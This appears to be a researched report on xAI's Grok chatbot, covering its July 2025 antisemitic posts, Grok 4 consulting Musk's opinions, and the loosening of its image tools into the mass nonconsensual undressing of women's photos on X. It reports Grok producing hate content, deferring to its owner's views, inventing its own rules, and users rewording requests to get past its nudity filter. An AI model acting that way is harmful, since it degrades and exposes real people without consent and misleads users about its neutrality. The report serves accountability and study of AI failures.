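Before the apology, people mostly suspected the line that xAI had published on Sunday. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organization, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how these systems respond. He said that someone who makes a system more "politically incorrect" will get a flood of such posts. xAI removed the line on Tuesday, evidently because it had doubts too. Willison guessed that the published lines caused the problem, and added a correction when xAI blamed different ones.

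The timing supports xAI's account. If The Verge's timestamp is right, the line had been public for about 31 hours when the code changed, and during that time users mainly noticed a shift to the right. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes a reply in which Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. That reply was partisan, but much less extreme than recommending camps. However, Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the AI nonprofit CivAI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the prompt changed on Monday, so the interval may have been shorter.

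The line could still have contributed. It was presumably in force on Tuesday alongside the retired instructions, at least until xAI removed it, and both encouraged similar behavior. xAI has not said when it first used the retired instructions or how Grok behaved then. If an earlier Grok followed them without praising Hitler, something newer must have helped cause the July posts, and the lines from Sunday would be an obvious candidate.

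Some replies from the weekend don't fit either explanation. Between Musk's announcement on Friday and the publication of the new lines on Sunday, Grok told a user that Jewish executives still dominated the leadership of major film studios, and that critics blamed this for progressive themes some people consider "subversive". The retired instructions cannot have caused this reply if xAI dated their return correctly. The new public lines may have been active before xAI published them, since the company updated its collection by hand, or the improvement Musk announced may have included changes xAI never disclosed. If neither happened, Grok could already produce antisemitic tropes under its previous prompt. Grok was not simply obeying Musk, since on Saturday it also claimed that cuts by Musk and Trump had contributed to the flood deaths.

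Musk said Grok had been too compliant, which puts more of the responsibility on users. Many of them provoked it. Patrick Hall of George Washington University compared the episode with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users baited into praising Hitler within 24 hours of its release in 2016. Compliance is also part of xAI's explanation, because a chatbot that matches the tone of every thread is easy to lead.

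However, Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references were unprompted, and in NPR's account Grok brought up the surname Steinberg itself. Musk also left out the reason for Grok's compliance, which by xAI's own account was a set of instructions the company had written. The Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to ‘tell like it is.’* (2025) cites Nate Persily, a Stanford law professor, who thought the bigger and more interesting question was whether the chatbot's instructions had been biased and flawed all along, rather than whether people could trick it into saying terrible things.

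A third theory is that Grok's training data caused the posts. Mahadevan said that xAI had trained Grok partly on posts from X, where misinformation and conspiracy theories are common, and Hall noted that developers first train such models on unfiltered text from the internet. This training probably explains how Grok had learned the meme about Jewish surnames, but not why the worst posts came on 8 July, since Grok's answers had depended on the same training data for months. Musk's June appeal for politically incorrect facts is also an unlikely cause, because there is no public evidence that xAI had trained the model then in use on the replies.

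### The line returns

xAI soon allowed politically incorrect claims again. The New York Times found that the company restored the earlier prompt on 15 July, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. No outbreak comparable to that of 8 July followed, although Grok's French posts about Auschwitz in November show that the underlying problem had not disappeared.

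Reports conflict on the exact date. BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* says that the mid-July update apparently removed the permission. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* quotes the permission as still in the published prompt after the same update. The reports may differ partly because xAI used several prompt files, which it could edit separately. The Decoder had already found the permission in Grok 4's prompt on 11 July. After the apology, it found a stricter version that required "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims", which it quotes in *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. At least one version of Grok therefore had the permission back within days.

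The line returned without another disaster, which is good evidence that it was not enough to cause one by itself. But this is weak evidence that the line was harmless on 8 July, because xAI had since made other changes that could make a dangerous permission fairly safe. It had deleted the retired instructions, replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4, announced a block on hate speech before Grok posts, and added monitoring. A new instruction also let Grok ignore a user's restrictions on the format of an answer to a political question, such as a demand for one word.

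xAI could have separated these effects by rerunning the threads of 8 July with the public line removed and everything else unchanged. It has not said whether it did.

### Grok 4 looks up its surname and its owner

Grok 4 soon had problems too, caused by its internet searches. It had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet and found a viral meme about MechaHitler. xAI gave this explanation on 15 July, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces in *We spotted a couple of issues with Grok 4 recently*. The scandal had left so much material online that it affected the next model's answers about itself.

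Grok 4 also looked up Musk's opinions. Willison asked it whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanded a one-word answer. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and cited his position in its visible reasoning. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports similar searches on abortion, immigration and the First Amendment. Grok did not search for Musk's views when asked about the best type of mango.

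The published system prompt did not tell Grok to consult Musk. Willison thought Grok had probably inferred that Musk's views were relevant to its own from the facts that xAI built it and Musk owned xAI. Grok's response to a differently worded question supports this theory. When a user asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom "you" support, Grok drew on a range of sources and made tables of arguments for and against.

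xAI largely confirmed the explanation. It said that when users asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then looked for what xAI or Musk might have said, so as to align itself with the company. This was not steering in the sense of a deliberate instruction, but for a user who asked about abortion, the result could be much the same.

By 13 July, xAI had added a note to the prompt saying that this behaviour was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that it was working on correcting the model itself. Two days later, it instructed Grok to base its answers on "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. xAI also told Grok not to trust outside sources and to avoid searching when asked about its own identity. These edits quickly dealt with the two known cases, but they did not show what else the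 model might infer about its loyalties.

Outsiders had little information about Grok 4's training and safety tests. The Decoder noted that xAI had not released a system card, the document in which a developer describes them. Willison praised the model's abilities but told the Associated Press that people who buy software "don't want surprises like it turning into 'mechaHitler'".

### Forty-one political questions

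The New York Times analysis of Grok's political shifts also provides evidence about the July prompts. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. They used xAI's developer API and added the system prompts that the company had used on X at different dates. This let them recreate older versions of Grok and see how its answers had changed.

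One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, the subject that had annoyed Musk in June. With the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to say because it lacked "neutral statistics". With the 6 July prompt, it answered that data suggested the left was associated with more violent incidents. On another question, the 8 July version said that the number of genders was potentially infinite, while the 11 July version called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two.

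The answer about violence shows how a permission can steer a model's answers. The 6 July prompt encouraged politically incorrect claims and told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased. Under these instructions, Grok went from declining to answer to making a claim that the evidence contradicts, although the prompt did not tell it to blame the left. The test does not show which of the two instructions mattered more.

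Musk's involvement is clearer in another of the paper's examples. When Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk said he would "fix that by morning". New England Public Media (2025) reports that Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, a favourite concern of Musk's. This fits the definition of steering much better than anything in the retired instructions, because Musk disliked a particular answer and xAI replaced it with one closer to his opinion.

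The Times also tested a version of Grok for businesses that runs without the editorial instructions used on X. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, so the slant on X seems to have come mainly from the prompt. That supports part of xAI's defence of its model. But survey questions about politics cannot show how the same model would respond to a neo-Nazi in a hostile thread, which is where Grok failed. According to Digital Watch's *Musk's influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate*, later changes moved Grok's answers on X back towards neutrality.

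### What the posts cost xAI

The clearest commercial loss was a deal with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the US government. Wired reported that xAI was about to join other AI companies in offering its chatbot to federal employees, and that the government withdrew after the antisemitic posts. The Independent's *Trump officials wanted to give Musk's xAI a huge contract* repeats this account. Heise's *Grok's anti-Semitic tirades cost xAI government contract* says only that the posts "probably" cost xAI the contract.

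The loss was temporary. In September the GSA agreed to let federal agencies buy Grok 4 for 42 cents until March 2027, according to FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation* (2025). An official said that the agency's safety team had tested Grok 3 and Grok 4 for bias, tried to reproduce the July failures, and looked for their cause. The agency then judged Grok 4 acceptable under the team's guidelines, but FedScoop did not report the test results. OpenAI and Anthropic were charging agencies only a dollar a year, so xAI had lost little direct income and had mainly lost time in the competition for government users.

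The Defense Department was less deterred. On 14 July, six days after the posts, xAI celebrated a $200 million Pentagon contract and a new division for government customers, according to *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025). More than 30 advocacy organizations objected in a letter to the White House budget office, writing that using Grok contradicted the administration's own policy against ideological bias in AI.

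The Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights group that had defended Musk earlier in the year, called the update "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic". Linda Yaccarino resigned as chief executive of X on 9 July, but did not say whether the posts influenced her decision. On the same day Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, asked the European Commission to investigate a possible breach of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, according to Agence Europe's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts*. He told a radio station that "freedom of speech belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence". He also warned that Poland could ban X.

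TheWrap's *X User Threatens to Sue Elon Musk* reports that Stancil said he was considering suing Musk and X. Persily told The Washington Post that any broad attempt to restrict hateful but legal speech by AI tools would conflict with US constitutional protections, but that a judge might hold a developer responsible if its chatbot defamed someone.

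## How the limits on Grok's images were loosened, 2024 to 2025

The limits on Grok's images loosened over about a year, whereas the instruction changes that preceded its text scandals took effect within hours. During that year, xAI added image generation, a more realistic model, photo editing, sexualized companions and finally a video tool with a setting for nudity. The companions and the video tool, the two openly sexual products, appeared only in July 2025, after X users had already begun using Grok to undress women in photographs.

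### A borrowed image generator

Grok began generating images on 14 August 2024, for paying subscribers of X. xAI used Flux, a model from the German start-up Black Forest Labs, which had launched two weeks earlier. Musk described this as a stopgap until xAI finished its own system. Axios' *Musk's Grok bot generates AI images with few limits* (2024) reports that Black Forest Labs appeared to have built Flux with few of the built-in limits that competitors included.

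In *X's new AI image generator will make anything*, Robertson describes The Verge's tests of Grok. It drew Donald Trump in a dark uniform with Nazi-style insignia, and Barack Obama holding a knife near Joe Biden's throat. When the testers typed "sexy Taylor Swift", it drew the singer reclining in a semi-transparent lace bra. It refused only one request, for an image of a naked woman. The Guardian's *Grok doesn't reject prompts depicting violent and explicit content* adds that ChatGPT and similar tools had blocked many images of the kinds Grok would make.

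Goldman tested the limit on nudity by asking several times for a nude Taylor Swift. Each time, she received a clothed figure with the description "Taylor Swift in a professional setting", which suggests that Grok had rewritten her request before passing it to Flux. If so, the chatbot, not the image model, imposed the limit, and a user who found the right wording could get around it. Startup Daily's *Elon Musk’s AI generator, Grok, is lacking filters* (2024) reports that some users claimed to have done so.

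From the start, therefore, the limits barred nudity but did not require the consent of the person shown. The image of Swift in a lace bra was allowed even though she had not agreed to it.

xAI did not present this limit to the public as a policy. GZERO Media's *What the Grok is going on?* notes that the company reportedly banned nudity but had not published its content rules in detail. Grok itself told users that it avoided pornography and misleading deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of real people. But its list of rules changed when The Verge asked again, and Robertson thought Grok was probably making them up. xAI did not reply when she asked whether it had any guardrails. Musk commented that the tool was letting people "have some fun".

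### xAI's own model

xAI replaced Flux in December 2024 with Aurora, a model it had built itself. Aurora appeared in Grok's menu on a Saturday without notice and vanished within hours, as Tom's Guide's *xAI launches and then pulls Aurora image generator in Grok* reports. xAI launched it officially two days later.

TechCrunch tried Aurora during those first hours and reported in *Elon Musk's X gains a new image generator, Aurora* (2024) that it did not refuse to draw public figures, including a bloodied Trump, but "stopped short of nudes". heise online concluded in *xAI integrates new image generator Aurora into Grok* that xAI had changed the supplier and the model but kept the loose limits.

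Aurora made Grok's images more realistic, and it arrived on the same weekend that Grok became free for most X users. xAI used the model's ability to draw real people as a selling point. In its announcement, *Grok Image Generation Release* (2024), it advertised "realistic portraits of humans" and did not mention any limits on content. It also implicitly advertised its competitors' limits by comparing how several systems responded to a request for a picture of Musk. The Decoder's *xAI's Aurora image model becomes official, built from scratch* (2024) reproduces the comparison, in which the models from Google and OpenAI refuse.

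The announcement also promised photo editing "soon". Aurora is an autoregressive model, so it builds an image piece by piece, predicting each piece from the earlier ones, much as a language model predicts the next word. xAI trained it on mixed text and images, so its input can include a user's photograph along with a written request. xAI illustrated this by turning a photograph of a cat into a Japanese-style cartoon. The same ability would let a user change what a woman in a photograph was wearing.

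### Editing photographs in public

xAI introduced editing in two stages. TestingCatalog's *X enhances Grok AI with image editing leveraging Aurora model* (2025) found an "Edit" button on 1 February 2025 that worked on pictures Grok had generated. In March, users could upload their own photographs and describe the changes they wanted. The Decoder's *Grok 3 adds deeper search and AI image editing capabilities* says that xAI was rolling this out "quietly", without an official announcement, and compares it to the editing in Google's Gemini. Photo editing did not in itself make Grok more permissive than its rivals, and most edits harm nobody.

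In the same month, xAI made Grok much more public by letting any user tag it in a reply to somebody else's post and receive an answer in the thread. Musk announced the feature on 7 March, posting "Ask @grok is now live," according to the Taiwanese technology site KOCPC (2025). heise online's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X* found only a few restrictions on it.

By early May, Grok was also editing photographs in these replies. A user would reply to a woman's photograph with "remove her clothes", and Grok would post a version in which she wore a bikini or lingerie, or sometimes a link to a separate chat that contained the image. Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, noticed the practice, and Maiberg (2025) reported on it for 404 Media in *Grok AI allegedly misused to ‘Remove Clothes’ from women’s photos on X*. Dozens of users seemed to be making such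 requests, and the practice seems to have first become popular in Kenya, according to Newcombe, in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect*.

Grok still refused to show anyone completely naked, unlike the "nudify" apps that 404 Media had reported on for years, which produce full nudes from any photograph. But Maiberg considered Grok's version particularly bad because it was so easy to use and the result often appeared directly below the woman's own post. Users did not need to find an obscure app or save the photograph, and others in the thread could see both the image and how to make one.

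In one thread, Grok had already put a woman in her underwear when a user asked it to go further. It refused, saying that depicting nudity could violate her privacy and consent, though the same objection applied to the image it had just posted. This was consistent with The Verge's test nine months earlier, in which Grok allowed sexualized images of real people but refused nudes. But it now worked from photographs of private individuals as well as from its knowledge of what celebrities look like.

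xAI does not appear to have defended this as a choice. X did not immediately respond to 404 Media. The nearest thing to a statement came from Grok, which told Phumzile Van Damme, a South African activist, that the incident "highlights a gap in our safeguards" and that "we" were reviewing policies. This was a chatbot's output and not a commitment by the company. Soon after the report, Grok did begin to answer such requests with "I can't help with that", according to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*, so somebody at xAI had probably tightened a limit. Existing images remained online. The fact-checking organization Dubawa found one edit that had 121,700 views on 24 May, as it reports in *How X users are exploiting Grok AI's prompt to undress women* (2025).

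### Companions and a button for nudity

In July 2025, the month of the antisemitic posts, xAI added "companions", animated characters that talk with the user and have a mode for sexual content. The best known was Ani, a sexualized anime-style woman who offered to make users' lives "sexier". *Elon Musk AI's Fake Nudes Are a Provocation Too Far* (Olson, 2026) describes a flirtatious avatar that "strips on command". Unlike the edits in May, this was plainly deliberate, since a company has to design a character's body, clothes and manner of speaking. xAI also adjusted these designs, toning down another companion, an abusive red panda called Bad Rudy, after users complained.

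Grok Imagine followed on 28 July, at first through a waiting list. By 5 August, subscribers to X's and xAI's premium plans could use it on Apple devices, as Cyber Daily's *Grok’s new AI image generator can make NSFW content* (2025) reports. The tool generates pictures from text and turns them into short videos, for which users choose one of four settings: Custom, Normal, Fun and Spicy.

Grok had refused reporters' requests for nudes before xAI released Grok Imagine, which offered nudity as a feature through its "Spicy" mode. ETCentric's *Grok Imagine from xAI Offers Video Generation, ‘Spicy’ Mode* says that the release came "with little fanfare", but xAI listed the mode openly in a menu and Musk demonstrated the tool himself. *From Taylor to Scarlett* (Ticong, 2025) quotes his description of it as "optimized for maximum fun".

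### The first tests of Spicy mode

On 5 August, Jess Weatherbed of The Verge published the test that attracted the most attention. She asked Grok Imagine for Taylor Swift celebrating at the Coachella music festival. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Imagine Slammed for Creating Taylor Swift Deepfakes*, this mild prompt could produce more than 30 images, with Swift in suggestive outfits. Weatherbed then used the Spicy setting to turn a picture into a video in which the figure of Swift stripped and danced in a thong. RAINN, a large American organization against sexual violence, quotes her in its statement *Grok’s ‘Spicy’ AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse* as writing that the tool produced "fully uncensored topless videos" of Swift the first time she used it.

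The headline of The Star's *Elon Musk's AI made fake Taylor Swift nudes* (2025) overstates the finding by saying that no prompt was needed. Weatherbed had typed a prompt, though it did not mention nudity, and she had chosen a setting that users would expect to add sexual content. The software generally allowed nudity, and nothing stopped it from applying that permission to a named celebrity.

Other testers found more restrictions. TechCrunch ran into some limits on celebrity images, according to The Verge's launch report, *xAI’s new Grok image and video generator has a ‘spicy’ mode*. Tom's Guide's *Grok launches AI image generator with a NSFW 'spicy mode'* (2025) also notes that several of TechCrunch's more explicit requests returned blurred images marked "moderated". PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* (2025) reports that users generally found nudity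 slightly difficult but not impossible to obtain. Gizmodo made about 24 Spicy videos of politicians, celebrities and technology executives, and KOCPC writes that the tool blurred or blocked some of them.

These tests were small, and reporters ran them within days of the launch, while xAI was still changing the product. Much of the other coverage, including *Grok generating AI nudes of Taylor Swift without being prompted, report finds* (Hawkinson, 2025), repeats Weatherbed's result without adding evidence. Still, Gizmodo's test makes it unlikely that her result was a one-off failure. The filters worked inconsistently and did not reliably protect even a woman as famous as Swift.

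Clare McGlynn, a law professor who has helped draft a law against pornographic deepfakes, told the BBC, "This is not misogyny by accident, it is by design" (quoted in Firstpost's *Grok's at it again*). xAI added the Spicy setting deliberately, but it is less clear whether the company also intended it to undress real women, because its rules restricted such images and its filters stopped some of them. Still, xAI should have seen the risk. Explicit fakes of Swift had spread on X early in 2024, until X blocked searches for her name, and the "remove her clothes" requests had begun only three months before Spicy launched.

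Musk did not address the matter that day and kept promoting Grok Imagine, according to The Star. Later that month, a coalition of consumer groups asked for an official investigation in the Consumer Federation of America's *Spicy Grok Request for Investigation Consumer Coalition* (2025).

### A rule that nobody applied

xAI's acceptable use policy, the terms that its customers agree to, prohibited "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner". It separately prohibited sexualizing children. A topless video of Swift stripping appears to break the first of these rules. If so, it was spillover from the permission for nudity.

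A clause like this binds the customer but doesn't change what the model will generate. It gives xAI grounds to close an account after someone has made the image, if the company finds out. To prevent the image, xAI would have to build the rule into the product, so that the software detects requests that would produce sexual images of real people and refuses them.

The sexual images in Weatherbed's test should have been easy to prevent. Her prompt included a real person's name, and the sexual element came from a menu option, Spicy, which xAI could have disabled for such prompts. Photographs of unknown women are harder to handle, because the software cannot determine whether the user is the woman herself, a partner with her permission, or a stranger. A developer can deal with that uncertainty by refusing all sexual edits of photographs of people. Some adults would then be unable to make sexual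 images of themselves, but that is a fairly small loss compared with the harm to women who never agreed.

The rule's wording also left a gap, because a picture of a woman in a bikini is not pornographic by most definitions. The edits of May 2025 may therefore have complied with the ban even though the women had not consented. Perfect enforcement might have stopped the topless video but not most of the "remove her clothes" replies, while a rule based on consent would have covered both.

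### Invented adults and real people

Critics of Spicy mode often objected both to Grok making sexual content at all and to its making such content about real people. xAI chose to allow sexual content, and that choice has a reasonable defence. Adults write and read erotic novels, films show nudity, and refusing every request for sexual pictures of invented adults would be over-refusal on a large scale. This defence covers Ani and the invented women in many early Spicy videos.

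Some people also object to this content because they think such characters encourage contempt for women or unhealthy attachment to software. Any such product also needs an effective way to keep children out. These objections concern the effects on users and society. They do not depend on an identifiable victim, and someone can accept or reject them without changing their mind about the video of Swift.

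Erotica about invented characters and sexual images of real people are easy to separate in principle, but Grok Imagine used the same prompt box and Spicy button for an invented woman and for a celebrity. A photorealistic model also has to learn from pictures of real people, so the developer cannot make it safe just by telling users to invent their subjects. Ani presents much less of this problem because she is a fixed cartoon character. A developer that wants to allow erotica could therefore restrict it to drawn characters or to text. It would lose some customers, but the limit would be far easier to enforce.

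### Did each step lead to the next?

Some of the steps were technically necessary for later ones. Grok had to be able to edit photographs before users could ask it to undress a woman in one, and letting users tag it in a thread made the results more public. But this does not show that xAI permitted one thing because it had permitted another. The company promised photo editing in December 2024, before the misuse in May 2025, and Google was offering something similar. The companions did not need photo editing.

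Grok's limits sometimes tightened as well as loosened. Between August 2024 and May 2025, its image tools changed, but it refused nudes roughly as before. After 404 Media's report, Grok became stricter about undressing people in photographs. Then Spicy mode, part of a new product, dropped the earlier limit on nudity.

A commercial motive could explain why xAI kept loosening the limits. In August 2024, Goldman thought the hands-off approach was central to the appeal of Grok's images. A year later, Musk was advertising Grok Imagine's usage, claiming 34 million images within days. If xAI gained attention each time it permitted more, it had a reason to continue. However, Musk's figure does not separate Spicy videos from harmless pictures, and no public document shows that the reception of one feature persuaded xAI to build the next.

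The steps could also have a common cause. Musk had wanted a chatbot with fewer limits since before Grok could generate images, and that preference might have led to each decision independently. In that case, each step would seem to outsiders to have led to the next, but removing an early one, such as the lace bra image of 2024, would not have prevented Spicy mode. Internal plans would help to distinguish these explanations, especially any that show when xAI first decided to allow nudity and whether staff cited earlier launches to justify it.

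In May, xAI learned that users would ask Grok to undress real women, and it blocked some of the requests. It failed to apply that lesson in August, when it released a tool that undressed a real woman without being asked. Requests to undress real women returned to X on a far larger scale that winter. Digital Camera World's *The internet is calling out Grok for “nudifying” photos* (2026) links their return to another new feature and a fashion for AI bikini pictures.

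## The undressing of real people in photos, December 2025 to January 2026

X launched an image editor on 29 December 2025, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. It let users alter pictures on the site by typing what they wanted changed. In May 2025, 404 Media had found dozens of people asking Grok to undress women. After the editor's launch, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and researchers who sampled its output judged that between two fifths and two thirds of the images were sexualized.

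### How the editor reached so many people

Grok could already edit photographs on X before the launch. On 28 December it posted a picture of two girls in sexualized clothing, and AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that requests to undress people escalated throughout the month. The launch therefore made an existing abuse easier. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports that Virginia, which later sued over the images, says the company rolled out image generation and editing to all users in December. Anyone with an X account could use these tools without paying.

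Most people tagged Grok in replies to other people's posts. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, analysed 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok's account between 25 December and 1 January. About 95 percent were replies, and in 97.5 percent of those the person tagging Grok had not written the original post. These figures cover every kind of mention, including ordinary questions, so they don't show how often strangers undressed women. The later policy brief by AI Forensics describes all 50,000 posts as image requests, but Bouchaud found only that at least a quarter were. The words that stood out in the image requests included "her", "remove" and "bikini".

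A woman who had posted a photograph of herself had no say in whether Grok edited it. In January a coalition of attorneys general asked xAI, which also owned X, to let all users control whether Grok could edit their content, according to the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*.

As in May, Grok published the result itself. Salvaggio (2026), in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*, points out that Photoshop and most image generators do not automatically post their images online. On X, anyone could browse Grok's images by scrolling through the replies on its profile.

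Bouchaud also collected 20,000 images that Grok had posted. About 8,500 different users had requested them, so a small group could not have made all the requests, though a few users may have made many more than others. Thirty percent of the users showed a face in their profile picture, and software classed 83 percent of those as male. First names gave almost the same result.

### What set off the surge

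In the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) date the surge of interest to 31 December, when Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body superimposed on it. Using data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X, they found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times as many.

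Musk's posts came only two days after the editor, which makes their effects hard to separate. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that researches online hate and disinformation, estimated that Grok produced 4.6 million images from 29 December to 8 January. Subtracting the Times's total leaves at most about 200,000 for 29 and 30 December, or 100,000 a day, compared with almost 500,000 a day afterwards. If the two totals are comparable, the editor alone did not produce most of the increase. Musk probably helped to popularize the trend, although it could have grown in a similar way without him if it was already spreading.

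Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* cites a CNN report that the surge followed a meeting at which Musk expressed frustration about restrictions on Grok's image and video generation. Staff who had just heard the owner complain about existing limits had little encouragement to propose new ones, though complaining about restrictions is different from asking for a tool that undresses real people.

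### "Assume good intent"

Grok's published instructions contained little to stop it from making these images. On 7 January, Salvaggio pointed to line 13 of the public system prompt, where xAI told Grok that "teenage" or "girl" "does not necessarily imply underage".

xAI had written this line before it launched the editor. A GitHub user, pre63, in *Safety Instructions*, posted a copy of the instructions for Grok 4 and last updated it on 9 December 2025, almost three weeks before the launch. The line appears there as an example under a general rule to "assume good intent" and avoid "worst-case assumptions without evidence". The other example is that AI-generated invoices are not necessarily fraudulent. xAI also instructed Grok to treat users as adults, not to lecture them about edgy requests, and to place no restrictions on "fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes".

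The same text did prohibit child sexual abuse material (CSAM), including fictional depictions, and gave the safety instructions priority over all others. But its list of prohibited activities, which runs from trafficking to cyberattacks, does not mention sexual images of real adults who have not consented. Immediately before the sentence on fictional sexual content, xAI told Grok not to "enforce additional content policies". One such policy was xAI's own acceptable use policy, which banned pornographic depictions of real people. A chatbot that followed these instructions literally would have no reason to refuse a request to put a stranger in a bikini, and arguably would have a reason to comply.

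There is little doubt that xAI wrote these lines, since Virginia's lawsuit quotes them from the company's "published system prompt materials". It is uncertain how much they affected the edits on X. The copy comes from the Grok 4 chatbot, xAI kept several prompt files, and an image request also passes through other software. Nobody outside the company has shown how Grok would have handled the same requests without these lines.

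The good-intent rule reflected xAI's policy at the time, unlike the leftover instructions that the company blamed for the antisemitic posts in July. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), published at the end of December, describes its "basic refusal policy" in similar terms. Under that policy, xAI trains and instructs its public models to decline requests that show "clear intent" to commit crimes that risk severe harm to others.

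Such a test makes sense for information. Someone who asks how a poison works may be a nurse, a novelist or a murderer, and a chatbot that treats them all as suspects will refuse many harmless questions. The test works badly for edited photographs, because the picture can do harm whatever the user meant by it. A man who edits a colleague's photo to put her in a bikini as a joke may have no criminal intent, but she is just as exposed. A rule about the user's intentions does not address whether she agreed, which is what matters.

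The line about teenagers also has a defence, which is that people of 18 and 19 are teenagers and many adults call grown women girls, so refusing every sexual request that contains either word would be over-refusal. Salvaggio argued that the line might still lead Grok not to apply the ban on CSAM to some requests it should have refused. He also suggested that mentioning the words in this context could make Grok more likely to act on them, just as telling people not to think of an elephant makes them think of one. Both effects are plausible, but he did not test either.

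The line probably explains few of the edited photographs of children. Someone who replies to a girl's picture with a request about "her" uses neither word, so her age has to be judged from the photograph. To prevent the edit, xAI would have needed software that estimated the age of the person shown and refused when the estimate was uncertain.

xAI already had some means of recognizing sexual images. Salvaggio notes that Grok labelled pictures as unsuitable for work, so that users had to click before seeing them. The detection was often poor, in his view, but the company could have used it to block images before Grok posted them. It chose to put a warning on them instead.

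The filters were also weak against extremist content. In the same sample, Bouchaud found images of Hitler, Nazi symbols, and propaganda for the terrorist group Islamic State. Some of the requests named these things openly, so he concluded that xAI was not filtering users' messages adequately. AI Forensics makes the same point about the sexualized images, finding that direct requests were enough to produce them.

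### Counting requests and images

In one of the first measurements, Reuters watched requests to Grok for ten minutes on 2 January and counted 102 attempts to put people in bikinis. The count covers requests rather than the images Grok produced, and those ten minutes may not represent other times.

Bloomberg reported a longer analysis, covering the 24 hours from 5 to 6 January. It found that Grok was producing about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudified" images an hour, which would come to about 160,000 over the day. The hourly figure was 84 times the rate on the five leading deepfake websites.

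Bouchaud sampled 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January. He used Gemini, Google's AI model, to classify whether each one showed a person, how old the person looked, and whether the person was in "minimal attire" such as underwear or a bikini. Gemini put 53 percent of the images in that category, and 81 percent of the people in them appeared to be women. A manual check of 100 images confirmed these proportions. Only 6 percent of the sample showed recognizable public figures, so most of those pictured were probably ordinary users or minor influencers. Bouchaud did not claim that his collection was complete or that his findings held beyond it.

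At The New York Times, Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images that Grok had posted from 1 to 7 January. One model identified images of women, and the other classified those images as sexual or not. The reporters then checked a selection by hand and conservatively estimated that at least 41 percent of Grok's images were sexualized images of women. Applied to 4.4 million images, that share comes to 1.8 million.

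For comparison, the reporters cite research on Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, which hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Many of Grok's pictures showed a woman in swimwear instead, but Grok produced more pictures in an average day than the number of videos the forum had accumulated over years. It also showed them to people who had not gone looking for such material.

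### From 20,000 images to three million

The highest estimate comes from the CCDH, which is not a neutral observer of Musk's companies. Musk sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X, and his appeal against the dismissal of that lawsuit was still pending when the CCDH published its estimate on 22 January. But the arithmetic behind the estimate is easy to check.

MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) reports that the CCDH randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok posted publicly over 11 days and classified the sample with the help of AI. In South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*, a spokesperson called the sample "manually reviewed". Both descriptions can be true, since people may have checked the AI's results, but they don't show how many of the sampled images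 a person looked at.

The CCDH classed 12,995 images in the sample as sexualized, according to a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The calculation is then:

12,995 ÷ 20,000 = 0.65, or 65 percent

0.65 × 4.62 million = about 3.0 million

The CCDH's published figure of 3,002,712 is far less exact than it looks, because a different random sample of 20,000 would have contained slightly more or fewer sexualized images. The 95 percent margin of error for a sample this large is about two thirds of a percentage point either way, or roughly 30,000 images. The estimate could reasonably be anywhere from 2.97 to 3.03 million, so sampling error is a minor concern.

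The definition of a sexualized image affects the count much more. The CCDH counted an image as sexualized if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Under this definition, an ordinary beach picture could count. Counting only nudity or sexual acts would give a much lower number, but it would leave out most of what the women were complaining about, because the typical request was for a bikini.

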